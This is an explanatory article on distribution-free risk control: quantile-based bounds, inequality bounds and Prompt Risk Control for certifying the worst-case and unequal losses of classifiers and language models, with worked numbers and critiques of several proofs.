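# Richard Zemel's work on distribution-free risk control: Quantile Risk Control and Prompt Risk Control

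## What a distribution-free guarantee says, and why the average is not enough

Distribution-free risk control is a branch of statistics and machine learning that puts an upper limit on how badly a trained model will perform, with a stated probability that the limit is wrong. "Distribution-free" means that the limit holds whatever distribution the data follow, provided the test examples are drawn independently from the same population the model will later serve. The methods require only the model's outputs, so the same mathematics applies to an image classifier and to a large language model that can be reached only through a company's interface.

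Richard Zemel, a professor of computer science at Columbia University, helped extend these methods from average performance to the worst cases. According to Columbia Engineering's profile, *Richard Zemel*, he spent two decades at the University of Toronto, co-founded the Vector Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and directs ARNI, a US research institute on artificial and natural intelligence. In a 2023 interview with Columbia Engineering, *AI on the Brain*, Zemel said that many people trust AI systems too much and that the systems should be more open about their confidence and limitations.

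Most of this work is in three joint papers. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022; ICLR 2023) bounds the high end of a model's errors. *Distribution-Free Statistical Dispersion Control for Societal Applications* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2023; NeurIPS) bounds how unequally errors fall on people. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023; ICLR 2024) applies both sets of bounds to choosing the instructions given to a language model. Jake Snell, Thomas Zollo, Zhun Deng, Toniann Pitassi and Zemel worked on all three, and Todd Morrill joined them for the last.

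### Loss, risk and the failure probability

A loss is a score for one output, usually from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. A toxicity rating of a chatbot's reply can serve directly as a loss. ROUGE measures how much a summary overlaps with a reference summary, so higher is better, and Zollo and colleagues use one minus the ROUGE score as the loss. A risk is one number that summarises the losses over a whole population, such as their mean, their median, or the average of the worst tenth. The same set of losses yields many different risks, so the user has to decide which of them matters.

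Nobody can observe the risk itself, because the population includes cases that have not arrived yet. What a developer has is a validation set: n examples kept out of training, each with its loss. From those losses the method computes an upper bound on the risk, and the guarantee takes the form

P(risk ≤ bound) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user picks δ, the failure probability, in advance; 0.05 and 0.1 are common choices. The user also picks α, the highest acceptable risk, and deploys the model only if the bound is below it.

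The probability in the formula is over the draw of the validation set. The true risk is fixed but unknown, while the bound depends on which examples were drawn. If a thousand teams each collected their own validation set for the same model and computed a bound at δ = 0.05, on average no more than fifty would get a bound below the true risk, because their examples happened to be unusually easy. So δ limits the chance that the bound is too low, not the share of users who get bad answers.

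An example from Zollo and colleagues uses both kinds of percentage. An organisation wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of a chatbot's replies will have a toxicity score under 0.05. The 95% accounts for the chance that the randomly drawn validation data is misleading. Even when the guarantee holds, up to 7.5% of replies can be as toxic as the scale allows.

### From conformal prediction to bounds on the mean

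This line of work began with conformal prediction, for which Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders proved the basic theorem in the late 1990s. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains the method with an image classifier that gives every possible label an estimated probability. The aim is to return a set of labels that contains the true one at least 90% of the time. For each of, say, 500 held-out images, the user computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The user then sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 451st as a cutoff. For a new image, the set consists of every label whose score is at or below the cutoff.

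This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the 500, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 501 places in the sorted order. The chance that it falls among the lowest 451 is therefore at least 451/501, just over 90%. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which produces large, uninformative sets that still contain the true label with at least that probability.

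Later authors wanted to change two features of the conformal guarantee. It covers only one kind of loss, whether the set missed the true label. Its probability also averages over the held-out images and the new image together, so it does not separate an unlucky validation set from an unlucky user. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) kept the averaging but extended the guarantee to other losses. It gives a procedure for controlling the expected value of any loss that only rises or only falls as the user increases a single setting.

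Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, changed both. For the probability, they returned to tolerance regions, a statistical idea from the 1940s. A tolerance region contains, for instance, 90% of future cases, with 99% probability over the data used to set the region. For the loss, they allowed mistakes to differ in severity. In their example of brain scans, leaving a stroke out of the set of possible diagnoses has a loss of 100, while leaving out "normal" has a loss of 0.1. One setting controls the size of the sets. The user computes an upper bound on the mean loss at each size and picks the smallest size for which the bound is below α there and at every larger size. Because larger sets never raise the loss, searching over sizes doesn't add to the failure probability.

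Many decisions involve options with no natural order from risky to safe, such as twenty-five candidate prompts for a chatbot. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for such an order by treating the choice as a set of statistical tests. Each test starts from the hypothesis that a candidate's risk exceeds α. The validation losses yield a p-value, which is small when the data would be surprising under that hypothesis, and the candidate passes only if its p-value is below a threshold. With many candidates, one might pass by luck, so the threshold has to be stricter. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, sets it to δ divided by the number of candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that passes then has a risk of at most α, so the user can choose whichever of them does best on some other measure, even on the same data. If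 none passes, the method returns nothing.

### Hoeffding's bound on 500 examples

All of these methods need some way of getting from an average over n examples to a limit on the average over the population. The simplest is Hoeffding's inequality. For independent losses between 0 and 1, it states that the chance of the true mean exceeding the sample mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound:

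true mean ≤ sample mean + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ), with probability at least 1 − δ.

If a model has a mean loss of 0.05 on 500 validation examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is √(ln 20 / 1000), or about 0.055. The developer can then guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the model's expected loss is at most about 0.105.

The formula also shows that quadrupling the number of examples halves the margin, so 2,000 examples would give a bound of 0.077, and a margin of 0.01 would take about 15,000. Raising the confidence level has a smaller effect on the margin. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 on the original 500 examples raises the bound only to 0.118. Testing 25 candidates with a Bonferroni correction, which sets δ to 0.002 for each, raises it to about 0.129.

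Bates and colleagues present this version of the inequality as an illustration and recommend sharper ones for actual use. Its main weakness is that it ignores how much the losses vary. Two models with a sample mean of 0.05 get the same bound of 0.105, even if one errs slightly on every example and the other fails completely on a few. Bounds that use the observed variance are tighter. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Bates and colleagues discuss, gives about 0.067 for a model whose loss is 0.05 on every example, and about 0.094 for a model whose loss is 1 on a twentieth of the examples and 0 on the rest. But it is still only a bound on the mean. With enough data, both figures would settle at 0.05 and no longer show the difference between the models.

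### Quantiles and the worst cases

To describe the worst cases, Snell and colleagues work with the whole distribution of losses. Let F(x) be the share of cases whose loss is at most x; this function is the loss CDF, short for cumulative distribution function. The quantile function runs the other way. For a share p it returns the loss that this share of cases does not exceed, formally

F⁻¹(p) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ p.

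One can picture the population standing in a queue from the lowest loss to the highest, with F⁻¹(p) as the loss of the person a fraction p of the way along. The mean counts every place in the queue equally. Other risks count some places more than others, and Snell and colleagues, following work on financial risk by Dowd and Blake, write them all in one form:

R = ∫₀¹ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp.

The weight ψ(p) determines how much the p-quantile of the loss counts toward R. It is never negative and integrates to 1, so R is a weighted average of quantiles. Any risk of this form is called a quantile-based risk measure.

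Value at risk (VaR) puts all the weight on a single quantile level, β. At β = 0.9, it is the highest loss among the 90% of cases with the lowest losses, and it ignores the remaining 10% as outliers. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) weights the cases that VaR ignores equally, giving the average loss in the worst 1 − β share of cases. The VaR interval averages the quantiles between two levels, βmin and βmax, and suits a user who wants to exclude outliers but does not know exactly where they begin.

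### Two models with the same mean

Two models can have the same mean loss of 0.05 but distribute it differently. The even model has a loss of 0.05 in every case, while the all-or-nothing model has a loss of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest. If the loss measures the harm in medical advice, the even model gives slightly harmful advice to every patient, while the all-or-nothing model gives harmless advice to 95% of patients and the most harmful advice possible to the other 5%.

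| Risk measure | Weight ψ(p) | Even model | All-or-nothing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 for every p | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| VaR, β = 0.9 | all weight at p = β | 0.05 | 0 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 1/(1 − β) for p ≥ β, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| VaR interval, 0.9 to 0.98 | 1/(βmax − βmin) between the two, otherwise 0 | 0.05 | 0.375 |

The VaR row is the worrying one. At β = 0.9 VaR is 0, because 95% of people have a loss of 0, so a developer who chose by VaR would prefer the all-or-nothing model. Changing β does not help much unless the developer already knows how common the failures are, because VaR stays at 0 up to β = 0.95 and jumps to 1 immediately above it. CVaR at β = 0.9 averages over the worst tenth of people, half of whom have a loss of 1 and half a loss of 0, which gives 0.5. It would be 0.25 at β = 0.8 and 1 at β = 0.95. CVaR changes gradually with β, and the failures raise it above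 0 at every setting.

CVaR is not always the right choice. If the losses are costs that one company pays out of one budget, the mean determines the total bill. VaR is reasonable where the extreme values are mostly scoring errors. CVaR is also harder to estimate from limited data, because only 50 of 500 validation examples fall in the worst tenth. The case for CVaR is strongest where small improvements for some people don't make up for a severe failure for another. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) brings that concern into training, presenting a way to train one language model so that the user can adjust how strongly it avoids rare bad outputs while it is running. Prompt Risk Control instead leaves the model unchanged and provides a statistical guarantee.

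Deng and colleagues use a similar pair of predictors to make a point about fairness. The two have equal expected loss, but under one of them the worst-off members of the population bear most of the loss. Deng and colleagues are interested in measures of inequality such as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone bears the same loss and approaches 1 as the loss concentrates on a few people.

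A bound on the mean can be converted into a bound on the tail, but the result can be too weak to be useful. Since losses are never negative, the worst tenth of cases cannot contribute more than the total loss, so CVaR at 0.9 is at most ten times the mean. Ten times the Hoeffding bound of 0.105 is 1.05, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 1. Markov's inequality, the standard way to bound a quantile using the mean, gives the same limit for VaR. Snell and colleagues also found such conversions weak in their experiments. They instead use the sorted validation losses to bound the whole loss CDF at once. One of their tools is the Berk-Jones bound, which is more precise at the extremes than a band of constant width.

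## Quantile Risk Control: bounding the whole range of losses at once

Quantile Risk Control turns n validation losses into a step function that lies on or below the true loss CDF everywhere, except with probability δ, and derives every risk bound from that function. Snell and colleagues build it from the order statistics, which are the validation losses sorted from lowest to highest and written X₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ X₍ₙ₎.

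### Building the staircase

F(x) is the share of the population with a loss at or below x. F is unknown, so the share at or below the largest of 500 validation losses, F(X₍₅₀₀₎), is also unknown. But if the loss is continuous, the probability distribution of that share does not depend on F. A randomly drawn case is equally likely to fall at any point when the population is ordered by loss, so its value of F is uniform between 0 and 1. The values F(X₍₁₎), …, F(X₍ₙ₎) therefore have the same distribution as n uniform random numbers sorted from smallest to largest.

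Many losses are not continuous, and a loss that can only be 0 or 1 produces many ties. Snell and colleagues handle ties by writing each loss as F⁻¹(U), where U is a uniform random number. Since F(F⁻¹(U)) is never less than U, each F(X₍ᵢ₎) is at least as large as the corresponding sorted uniform number, so any lower bound that holds for the sorted uniform numbers also holds for the values F(X₍ᵢ₎).

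The method then has five steps, and the first three need no data.

1. Choose a statistic S that scores how low each sorted uniform number is for its rank and keeps the lowest of the n scores.
2. Compute the critical value s_δ, chosen so that S is at least s_δ with probability 1 − δ or more.
3. Translate s_δ back into a height bᵢ for each rank. With probability at least 1 − δ, F(X₍ᵢ₎) ≥ bᵢ for all n ranks at once.
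4. Draw the staircase. It is 0 below the smallest validation loss, bᵢ from X₍ᵢ₎ up to the next loss, and 1 only at the highest loss that is possible.
5. Compute the desired risk as if the staircase were the true loss CDF.

The fourth step is the most pessimistic choice the heights allow. F never decreases, so it is at least bᵢ from X₍ᵢ₎ to the next loss. No observations lie above X₍ₙ₎, so the staircase puts the remaining 1 − bₙ of the population at the maximum loss. Bounding the mean or CVaR therefore requires a known maximum, but bounding VaR does not as long as the chosen quantile is no higher than bₙ.

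### Why a low CDF gives a high risk

Suppose that 92% of cases have a loss of at most 0.2, but the staircase has a height of only 0.88 there. The true 90th percentile is then at most 0.2, while the staircase's 90th percentile is above 0.2. In general, if the staircase G and the true distribution function F satisfy G(x) ≤ F(x) for every x, then G⁻¹(p) ≥ F⁻¹(p) for every p. A quantile-based risk measure averages these quantiles with nonnegative weights, so the risk computed from G is at least the risk computed from F.

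The weights ψ appear only in the last step. Whenever the staircase lies below F, the bounds on the mean and on VaR and CVaR at every β all hold simultaneously. A developer who has reported a bound on the mean can therefore later give an auditor a bound on CVaR from the same validation losses, with no further correction to δ, and can even choose the risk measure after looking at the losses.

### Constant width and the Berk-Jones bound

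The simplest staircase is the observed CDF lowered by a constant. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality shows that lowering it by √(ln(1/δ)/2n) is enough. This equals Hoeffding's margin for the mean, so for 500 losses and δ = 0.05 the constant is again 0.055.

A constant margin wide enough for the middle of the range is far too wide for the worst cases at the top. The i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, whose spread depends on the rank i. With n = 500, the standard deviation is 0.022 for the 250th number, 0.010 for the 475th and 0.002 for the 500th.

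The Berk-Jones statistic corrects for this. For each rank i, it computes the probability that the i-th sorted uniform number would be as low as it was, then takes the smallest of these n probabilities. Each height bᵢ is then the s_δ-quantile of the Beta distribution for that rank, so every rank has the same small chance, s_δ, of failing. This chance has to be well below δ because the staircase could fail at any of the n ranks.

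With 100 validation losses, rank-specific limits can give an upper bound on the 90th percentile where DKW gives none. The k-th smallest loss is below the true 90th percentile only if at least k of the losses are. For a continuous loss, the number below it follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.9. The chance that 96 or more of the 100 losses fall below it is 2.4%, and the chance that 95 or more do is 5.8%. At δ = 0.05, the 96th smallest loss is therefore a valid bound, but the 95th is not. The DKW rank would be 100 × (0.9 + 0.122), or about 102, which is more than the number of losses.

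With 500 losses, the same binomial calculation gives the 462nd smallest as the bound, with a failure chance of about 4%. DKW gives 500 × (0.9 + 0.0547) = 477.4, which rounds up to the 478th. This leaves 22 losses above the DKW bound, compared with 38 above the binomial bound. DKW needs at least 150 losses to bound the 90th percentile, and the binomial calculation needs at least 29.

The binomial bound covers only one quantile, which the user must fix in advance. Berk-Jones covers all quantiles, but its bound on each is somewhat higher. Snell and colleagues also propose truncated versions of Berk-Jones that cover a chosen range of quantiles. For CVaR at β = 0.9, the low ranks hardly matter, so the one-sided version drops them. The bound at each remaining rank can then have a slightly higher probability of failure, which raises the stepwise lower bound on the loss CDF at those ranks. The two-sided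 version also drops the highest ranks and suits a VaR interval. After truncation, the user can still change the risk measure, but the bounds are tight only within the range that the retained ranks cover.

### Choosing among many candidates

To compare m candidates, the user applies the Bonferroni correction and builds each staircase with failure probability δ/m. With 500 candidates and δ = 0.05, that probability is 0.0001. By the union bound, the probability that at least one staircase fails is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities, which is δ.

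The union bound does not require independent predictors, although Snell and colleagues write in an appendix that it does. Correlation only makes the correction stricter than necessary. Two neighbouring thresholds on the same classifier produce almost the same predictions, so their bounds tend to fail on the same validation sets. If all 500 candidates were identical, the chance of any failure would be 0.0001 rather than 0.05. Dividing δ by 500 loosens the bounds moderately, raising the DKW constant on 500 losses from 0.055 to 0.096.

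### The experiments

The most complete test uses MS-COCO, a collection of photographs in which a model must detect 80 kinds of object. A classifier scores each kind, and the prediction is the set of kinds that score above a threshold. The loss gives equal weight to the share of present kinds missed and the share of absent kinds wrongly included. In each of 1,000 trials, Snell and colleagues randomly split 2,000 images into 500 for validation and 1,500 for testing, and chose among 500 thresholds with δ = 0.05.

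| Risk measure | Bound for individual quantiles or the mean | Constant-width band | Berk-Jones | Truncated Berk-Jones | Actual test risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.142 | 0.088 | – | 0.048 |
| VaR, β = 0.9 | 0.166 | 0.287 | 0.179 | – | 0.132 |
| VaR interval, 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.189 | 0.581 | 0.189 | 0.182 | 0.137 |
| CVaR, β = 0.9 | 0.454 | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The last column gives the risk at the threshold chosen using the tightest bound. A method designed for the mean clearly beats Berk-Jones on the mean, and the binomial bound beats it on a single quantile. For a user who is sure they need only one of those measures, the specialised method is the better choice. The truncated bound does best on the VaR interval and on CVaR, although its lead on the interval is small.

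The CVaR guarantee of 0.419 is still twice the actual value, and most of the gap comes from possible losses larger than any in the sample. With 500 losses and a failure probability of 0.0001, we cannot rule out that 1.8% of the population does worse than the largest observed loss. The staircase assigns all of those cases a loss of 1, and because CVaR averages over only the worst 10%, they contribute at least 0.18 to the guarantee. The constant margin of 0.096 produces the useless figure of 0.971 for the same reason. It puts 9.6% of the population at the maximum loss, which is nearly all of the worst 10%.

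The user's choice of which risk to minimise also matters. On Go Emotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled with 28 emotions, choosing the threshold with the lowest bound on the mean gave a VaR bound of 0.503. Choosing by VaR reduced this to 0.230 and raised the bound on the mean only from 0.147 to 0.178. In another experiment, the team bounded CVaR separately for two groups of nursery school applicants, divided by family financial status, and the truncated bound was the lowest for both groups.

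Snell and colleagues tested how often the bounds fail with one threshold fixed in advance, so no correction for multiple candidates was needed. The two-sided staircase rose above the true loss CDF at some point in 4.1% of trials on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and 4.3% on Go Emotions, close to the permitted 5%. The bound on the VaR interval failed in only 0.2% and 0.5% of trials. The staircase fails if it is too high at any single point, but a risk averages over many quantiles, so a small error at one level is usually offset by slack at the others. The bound is therefore close to exact for the whole CDF but loose for a single number computed from it.

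### Counting where the test losses can fall

Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, measured that looseness with 200 validation examples, a risk limit of 0.4 and a requested confidence of 90%. The truncated Berk-Jones bounds kept the test risk within the limit in all 1,000 runs on each of three tasks. Bounds this loose make the predictions less informative. On MS-COCO, for the VaR interval from 0.85 to 0.95, the risk was on average 0.309 away from the limit, and the prediction sets averaged 5.1 labels.

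Their alternative bounds the risk directly, without first bounding the CDF. The n sorted validation losses divide the range of losses into n + 1 bins, and each of the m losses in a future test batch will fall into one of them. If validation and test losses are i.i.d. and without ties, every possible list of bin counts is equally likely. For example, two validation losses and two test losses give three bins and six possible lists, each with probability 1/6. For each list, the method assigns every test loss the upper edge of its bin and computes the resulting risk. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of these risks. Realistic sizes give far too many lists to enumerate, so a computer draws them at random.

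On MS-COCO, this reduced the average gap from 0.309 to 0.066 and the size of the prediction sets from 5.1 labels to 3.1. The risk stayed within the limit in 90.4% of runs there, and in 92.5% to 95.9% of runs for the other five combinations of task and risk measure that Shi and colleagues tabulate. The figure was only about 84% for a large-sample approximation that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025.

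The improvement comes with two restrictions. The method assumes that each loss never increases as the user raises a single setting. The share of labels missed, which was the loss in these experiments, meets this assumption, but the balanced loss that Snell and colleagues used can increase because a larger set also includes more wrong labels. The guarantee also covers the risk on only one test batch of a stated size, here 500, whereas Quantile Risk Control bounds the risk in the whole population. Each new batch has its own chance, up to 10%, of exceeding the limit.

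The proof of the guarantee has a gap. The lists of bin counts are equally likely before anyone draws the validation losses, but not afterwards. Suppose losses are uniform between 0 and 1 and the two validation losses are 0.1 and 0.2. Both test losses then land in the top bin with probability 0.64, not the 1/6 that equal likelihood would give. Shi and colleagues nevertheless rank the possible risks for the validation losses at hand and treat the rank of the true one as uniform. For two validation and two test losses from this uniform distribution, with the mean as the risk and δ = 0.5, their intermediate inequality requires a probability of at least 1/2, but the exact value is 19/48, or about 0.40. The final guarantee still holds in this example, with probability 5/8, because rounding every loss up to the edge of its bin adds enough slack. The example therefore shows that the argument fails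 without disproving the theorem, and the experiments are consistent with the theorem. Until someone repairs the proof, the Berk-Jones bound is better justified.

### The same weights from a Bayesian argument

Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, had already derived a closely related bound with a different method. The expected loss is the area under the quantile function. Bayesian quadrature estimates the area under a curve from a few known points, using a probability distribution over the curves that could pass through them. Here the validation losses give the heights of n points on the curve, but their horizontal positions, F(X₍ᵢ₎), are unknown.

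The gaps between those positions follow a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution, under which every way of cutting a stick of length 1 into n + 1 pieces is equally likely. The curve never falls, so the area over each piece is greatest when the curve takes its right-hand height all the way across. With U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ as the lengths of the pieces and B as the maximum loss, the largest possible area is

L⁺ = U₁X₍₁₎ + … + UₙX₍ₙ₎ + Uₙ₊₁B.

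A computer draws many sets of lengths, and the 95th percentile of the resulting L⁺ values is the bound at 95% confidence. The average of L⁺ is the sum of the validation losses and B, divided by n + 1, which is the quantity that conformal risk control compares with α. In the limit of a very large test batch, the occupancy method gives this same bound for the mean.

Snell and Griffiths compared the two uses of L⁺ on 10,000 random splits of MS-COCO, with 1,000 validation images each. Conformal risk control, which limits only the average over validation sets, exceeded the risk limit in 43.8% of splits. Using the 95th percentile of L⁺ exceeded it in 5.1%, close to the intended 5%, and increased the size of the prediction sets only from 2.93 labels to 3.04. The method of Bates and colleagues with Hoeffding's bound never exceeded the limit, but its prediction sets had 3.57 labels.

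Snell and Griffiths state a Bayesian guarantee, whereas that of Quantile Risk Control is frequentist and concerns repeated draws of the validation set. Their guarantee is that, given the observed losses, the expected loss is below the bound with probability at least 95%, whichever prior distribution the user began with. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) also describes their guarantee as credibility conditional on the observed validation set. Many users would prefer a Bayesian guarantee of this kind, since they have only one validation set.

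However, the claim about every prior is too strong. The Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone sees the losses, but the proof still uses it afterwards. A user who already knew the loss distribution could work out each loss's exact position from its size, and after an unusually easy validation set would see that the bound was too low. The Bayesian reading therefore holds only if the sizes of the losses carry no information about their positions.

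*The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that attaching probabilities to intervals that lack frequentist validity misrepresents them, and that this matters most in regulated settings such as clinical trials. The Dirichlet upper bound on the mean is now known to have this validity. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved a conjecture Gaffke made in 2005, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) use this result in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* to show that the Dirichlet bound is correct with probability at least 1 − δ for i.i.d. losses from any distribution on [0, 1].

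The bound is also tight. At δ = 0.05, it is about 0.056 for 500 examples that each have a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.067 for the empirical Bernstein bound. For 25 losses of 1 and 475 of 0, the two bounds are about 0.069 and 0.094. Ming and colleagues found the corresponding two-sided interval shorter than every alternative in their simulations. Their result covers only the mean. For a single quantile, the large-batch version of the occupancy method reduces to the binomial rank calculation, which is also valid. Neither proof applies to CVaR, but a user who needs a proven finite-sample guarantee can still use the wider Berk-Jones bound.

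## Prompt Risk Control: choosing a prompt by its worst and most unequal results

A prompt is the text a developer places before each user's query, such as an instruction, a few worked examples or both. The same model produces different losses under different prompts, so each prompt counts as a separate predictor when we bound risk. Prompt Risk Control uses the bounds on means, quantiles and inequality to choose among prompts.

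### The risk-controlling prompt set

Zollo and colleagues define a risk-controlling prompt set as a subset P̂ of the candidate prompts for which

P(every prompt in P̂ has a risk of at most α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is again over the draw of the validation set, and one failure probability covers the whole subset.

To find such a set, the developer first fixes the list of candidate prompts. The model answers every validation query under every prompt, and a loss function scores the answers. For each prompt, the developer computes an upper bound on the chosen risk and keeps the prompt if the bound is below α. The developer then picks the remaining prompt that does best on some other measure, such as helpfulness.

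Most of the computation goes into generating answers, since testing 20 prompts on 3,500 queries each requires 70,000 answers. The Berk-Jones heights depend only on n and δ, so they can be calculated once and used for every prompt. The model and the setting that controls the randomness of its answers must be the same in validation and in use.

With 20 prompts and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni correction gives each bound a failure probability of 0.0025. This makes the test only slightly stricter. Suppose that at least 92.5% of replies must have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, and that each prompt has 3,500 validation replies. By the binomial calculation for a single quantile, a prompt tested alone passes if no more than about 6.7% of its validation replies exceed 0.05. With 20 candidates, the limit falls to about 6.3%. Bounding a second loss for every prompt would double the number of tests.

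### Why the final choice can reuse the data

The risk guarantee holds even if the developer uses the validation data again to choose a prompt from the set. Choosing and judging a winner on the same data is usually a mistake, because the winner may have scored well by luck. Here, as in Learn then Test, all 20 bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so the developer can pick any prompt in the set by any rule. The guarantee does not cover the measure used for picking. The winner's average helpfulness will tend to be an overestimate, because it is the highest of several noisy averages.

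Dividing δ by the number of candidate prompts does not correct for tuning those prompts on the validation set. In the extreme case, an optimiser could copy the validation answers into the prompt, which would then have a very low loss on those examples. More commonly, an optimiser might try 1,000 wordings on the validation set and submit the best 20. Dividing δ by 20 ignores the 980 it discarded. Dividing by 1,000 would be enough if all 1,000 were fixed in advance, but an optimiser writes each new prompt in response to earlier scores. With different validation data it would have written different prompts, which the correction does not count.

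Recent experiments show that a prompt's score on the data used to tune it can overstate its performance on new data. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 tuned prompts gained an average of 7.9 percentage points on the validation data used for tuning, but only 5.2 on test data. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a worse case on a question-answering task. An optimiser accepted one of 20 edits to a model's instructions because it raised the score on the selection data from 0.620 to 0.776, but the score on held-out data fell by 3.2 points. In other runs in the same study, the gains carried over well.

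The simplest remedy is to tune on separate training data and use the validation set only after the list is final. Later edits to the prompt require a new bound. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a confidence threshold determines which questions a model answers, with a risk limit of 0.10. When the researchers kept the threshold but switched to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the risk was 0.203. Recalibrating on answers to the new prompt reduced it to 0.067.

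### Bounding how unequally losses fall

The inequality bounds come from Deng and colleagues. For the losses X and X′ of two people drawn independently from the population, the Gini coefficient is

G = E|X − X′| / (2E[X]) = ∫₀¹ 2p F⁻¹(p) dp / ∫₀¹ F⁻¹(p) dp − 1.

The Gini coefficient G is half the expected gap between two randomly chosen people's losses, divided by the mean loss. Because the mean is in the denominator, overestimating the losses can make G too small. A lower bound on the loss CDF only guards against underestimating the losses, so the method also needs an upper bound on the CDF.

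Deng and colleagues obtain the upper bound by reflection. If U is uniform between 0 and 1, so is 1 − U, and the reflection turns the smallest of n such numbers into the largest. Let b₁, …, bₙ be the heights of the lower staircase. By symmetry, the share of the population with a loss strictly below X₍ᵢ₎ is at most 1 − bₙ₋ᵢ₊₁ for every i, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The two staircases give a high quantile function, Q_high, and a low one, Q_low, and the bound uses each where it does the most harm:

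G ≤ ∫₀¹ 2p Q_high(p) dp / ∫₀¹ Q_low(p) dp − 1.

Deng and colleagues write that reflection avoids having to build each side with failure probability δ/2. This is a mistake, because the two sides can fail on different validation sets. With a single validation loss and δ = 0.05, the lower bound fails when the uniform number is below 0.05 and the upper bound fails when it is above 0.95, so one of them fails 10% of the time. A developer can get 95% confidence in both by computing the heights at δ = 0.025 and then reflecting them.

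The Gini bound is tightest when losses are large. If 500 validation losses are all 0.6, a constant-width band with 95% confidence on both sides gives a bound of about 0.15. If they are all 0.05, the bound is about 2.4, which is useless because the coefficient cannot exceed 1. The band allows for a few unseen losses of 1, which raise the bound far more when the mean is only 0.05. Berk-Jones heights reduce this problem but do not remove it.

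To compare two groups, the developer computes upper and lower bounds on each group's risk and takes the largest difference that the bounds allow. If the median loss is between 0.10 and 0.16 in one group and between 0.12 and 0.20 in the other, the medians differ by at most 0.10. Unlike the Gini coefficient, this comparison requires group labels.

Deng and colleagues tested group bounds on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity and for mentions of race, gender and religion. A classifier estimated the probability that each comment was toxic, and the loss was the squared error of that estimate. The team compared 50 settings of the classifier's confidence, using 100 comments from each of four groups: those mentioning black women, white women, black men and white men. For the largest difference between (smoothed) group medians, the constant-width band gave an upper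 bound of 0.909, Berk-Jones gave 0.075, and a version with numerically optimised heights gave 0.016. The measured difference was 0.00004. For the average of the group means, the three bounds were closer together, at 0.368, 0.345 and 0.327, and the measured value was 0.204.

The optimised version uses gradient descent to find the heights that give the lowest bound on the chosen risk, then lowers them all until the required probability holds. The guarantee holds only if the losses used in this search are separate from those used to compute the bound.

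Nearly equal medians provide little information about serious errors. For comments mentioning black women, the best bound on the average loss in the worst quarter of cases was 0.855, so 100 comments were not enough to rule out very large errors in those cases.

### What a low Gini coefficient can hide

If four people have losses of 0, 0, 0 and 0.4, the Gini coefficient of their losses is 0.75. If each has a loss of 0.1 instead, the mean loss is the same but the coefficient is 0. The coefficient is also 0 if each has a loss of 1, the worst possible result, so a low value can mean uniformly bad service. The coefficient can also rise when nobody is worse off. If four people start with losses of 0.4 each and three of them improve to 0, it rises from 0 to 0.75.

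For losses between 0 and 1, a high mean forces the Gini coefficient down, because the coefficient can be at most one minus the mean. A prompt with a mean loss of 0.7, for example, cannot have a coefficient above 0.3. A developer who sets a Gini limit should therefore also limit the mean or CVaR. The same pair of staircases bounds all three, so the extra limits do not add to δ.

### Three experiments on models from 2022 and 2023

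Zollo and colleagues tried the method on three tasks, using δ = 0.05 for the code and chat tasks. The models they used are far behind current ones, so the results illustrate the method but don't show how safe today's chatbots are.

| Task and data | Model | Validation examples | Risk and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming (MBPP) | CodeLlama-7B | 500 | Mean error, no limit set | Bound close to the test error |
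| Chat (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | Flan-T5-XXL | 3,500 | Toxicity at the 92.5th percentile, α = 0.05 | Prompt with the best reward broke the limit; selected prompt kept it |
| Summaries of patients' questions (MeQSum) | Falcon-40B | 500 | Gini coefficient, α = 0.33 | More equal losses, lower average quality |

For the programming task, the team bounded the error rate of a single prompt without choosing among several. They did this in 100 random splits of the data, using Hoeffding's inequality and the tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. The tighter bound came close to the error on the test problems. A developer who has already benchmarked a prompt can get such a bound without collecting more data. The loss was 0 if at least one of ten generated programs passed all the tests, so the bound does not cover a user who runs only the first program.

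The chat experiment used the whole procedure. The reward was a separate model's score for the helpfulness of each reply. Of the 20 candidate prompts, the one with the highest average reward exceeded the toxicity limit on the test data, while the one with the highest reward among those that passed stayed within it. The two prompts are so similar that it would be hard to guess from the wording which was safer. The one that failed contained instructions to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the one that passed, to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind.

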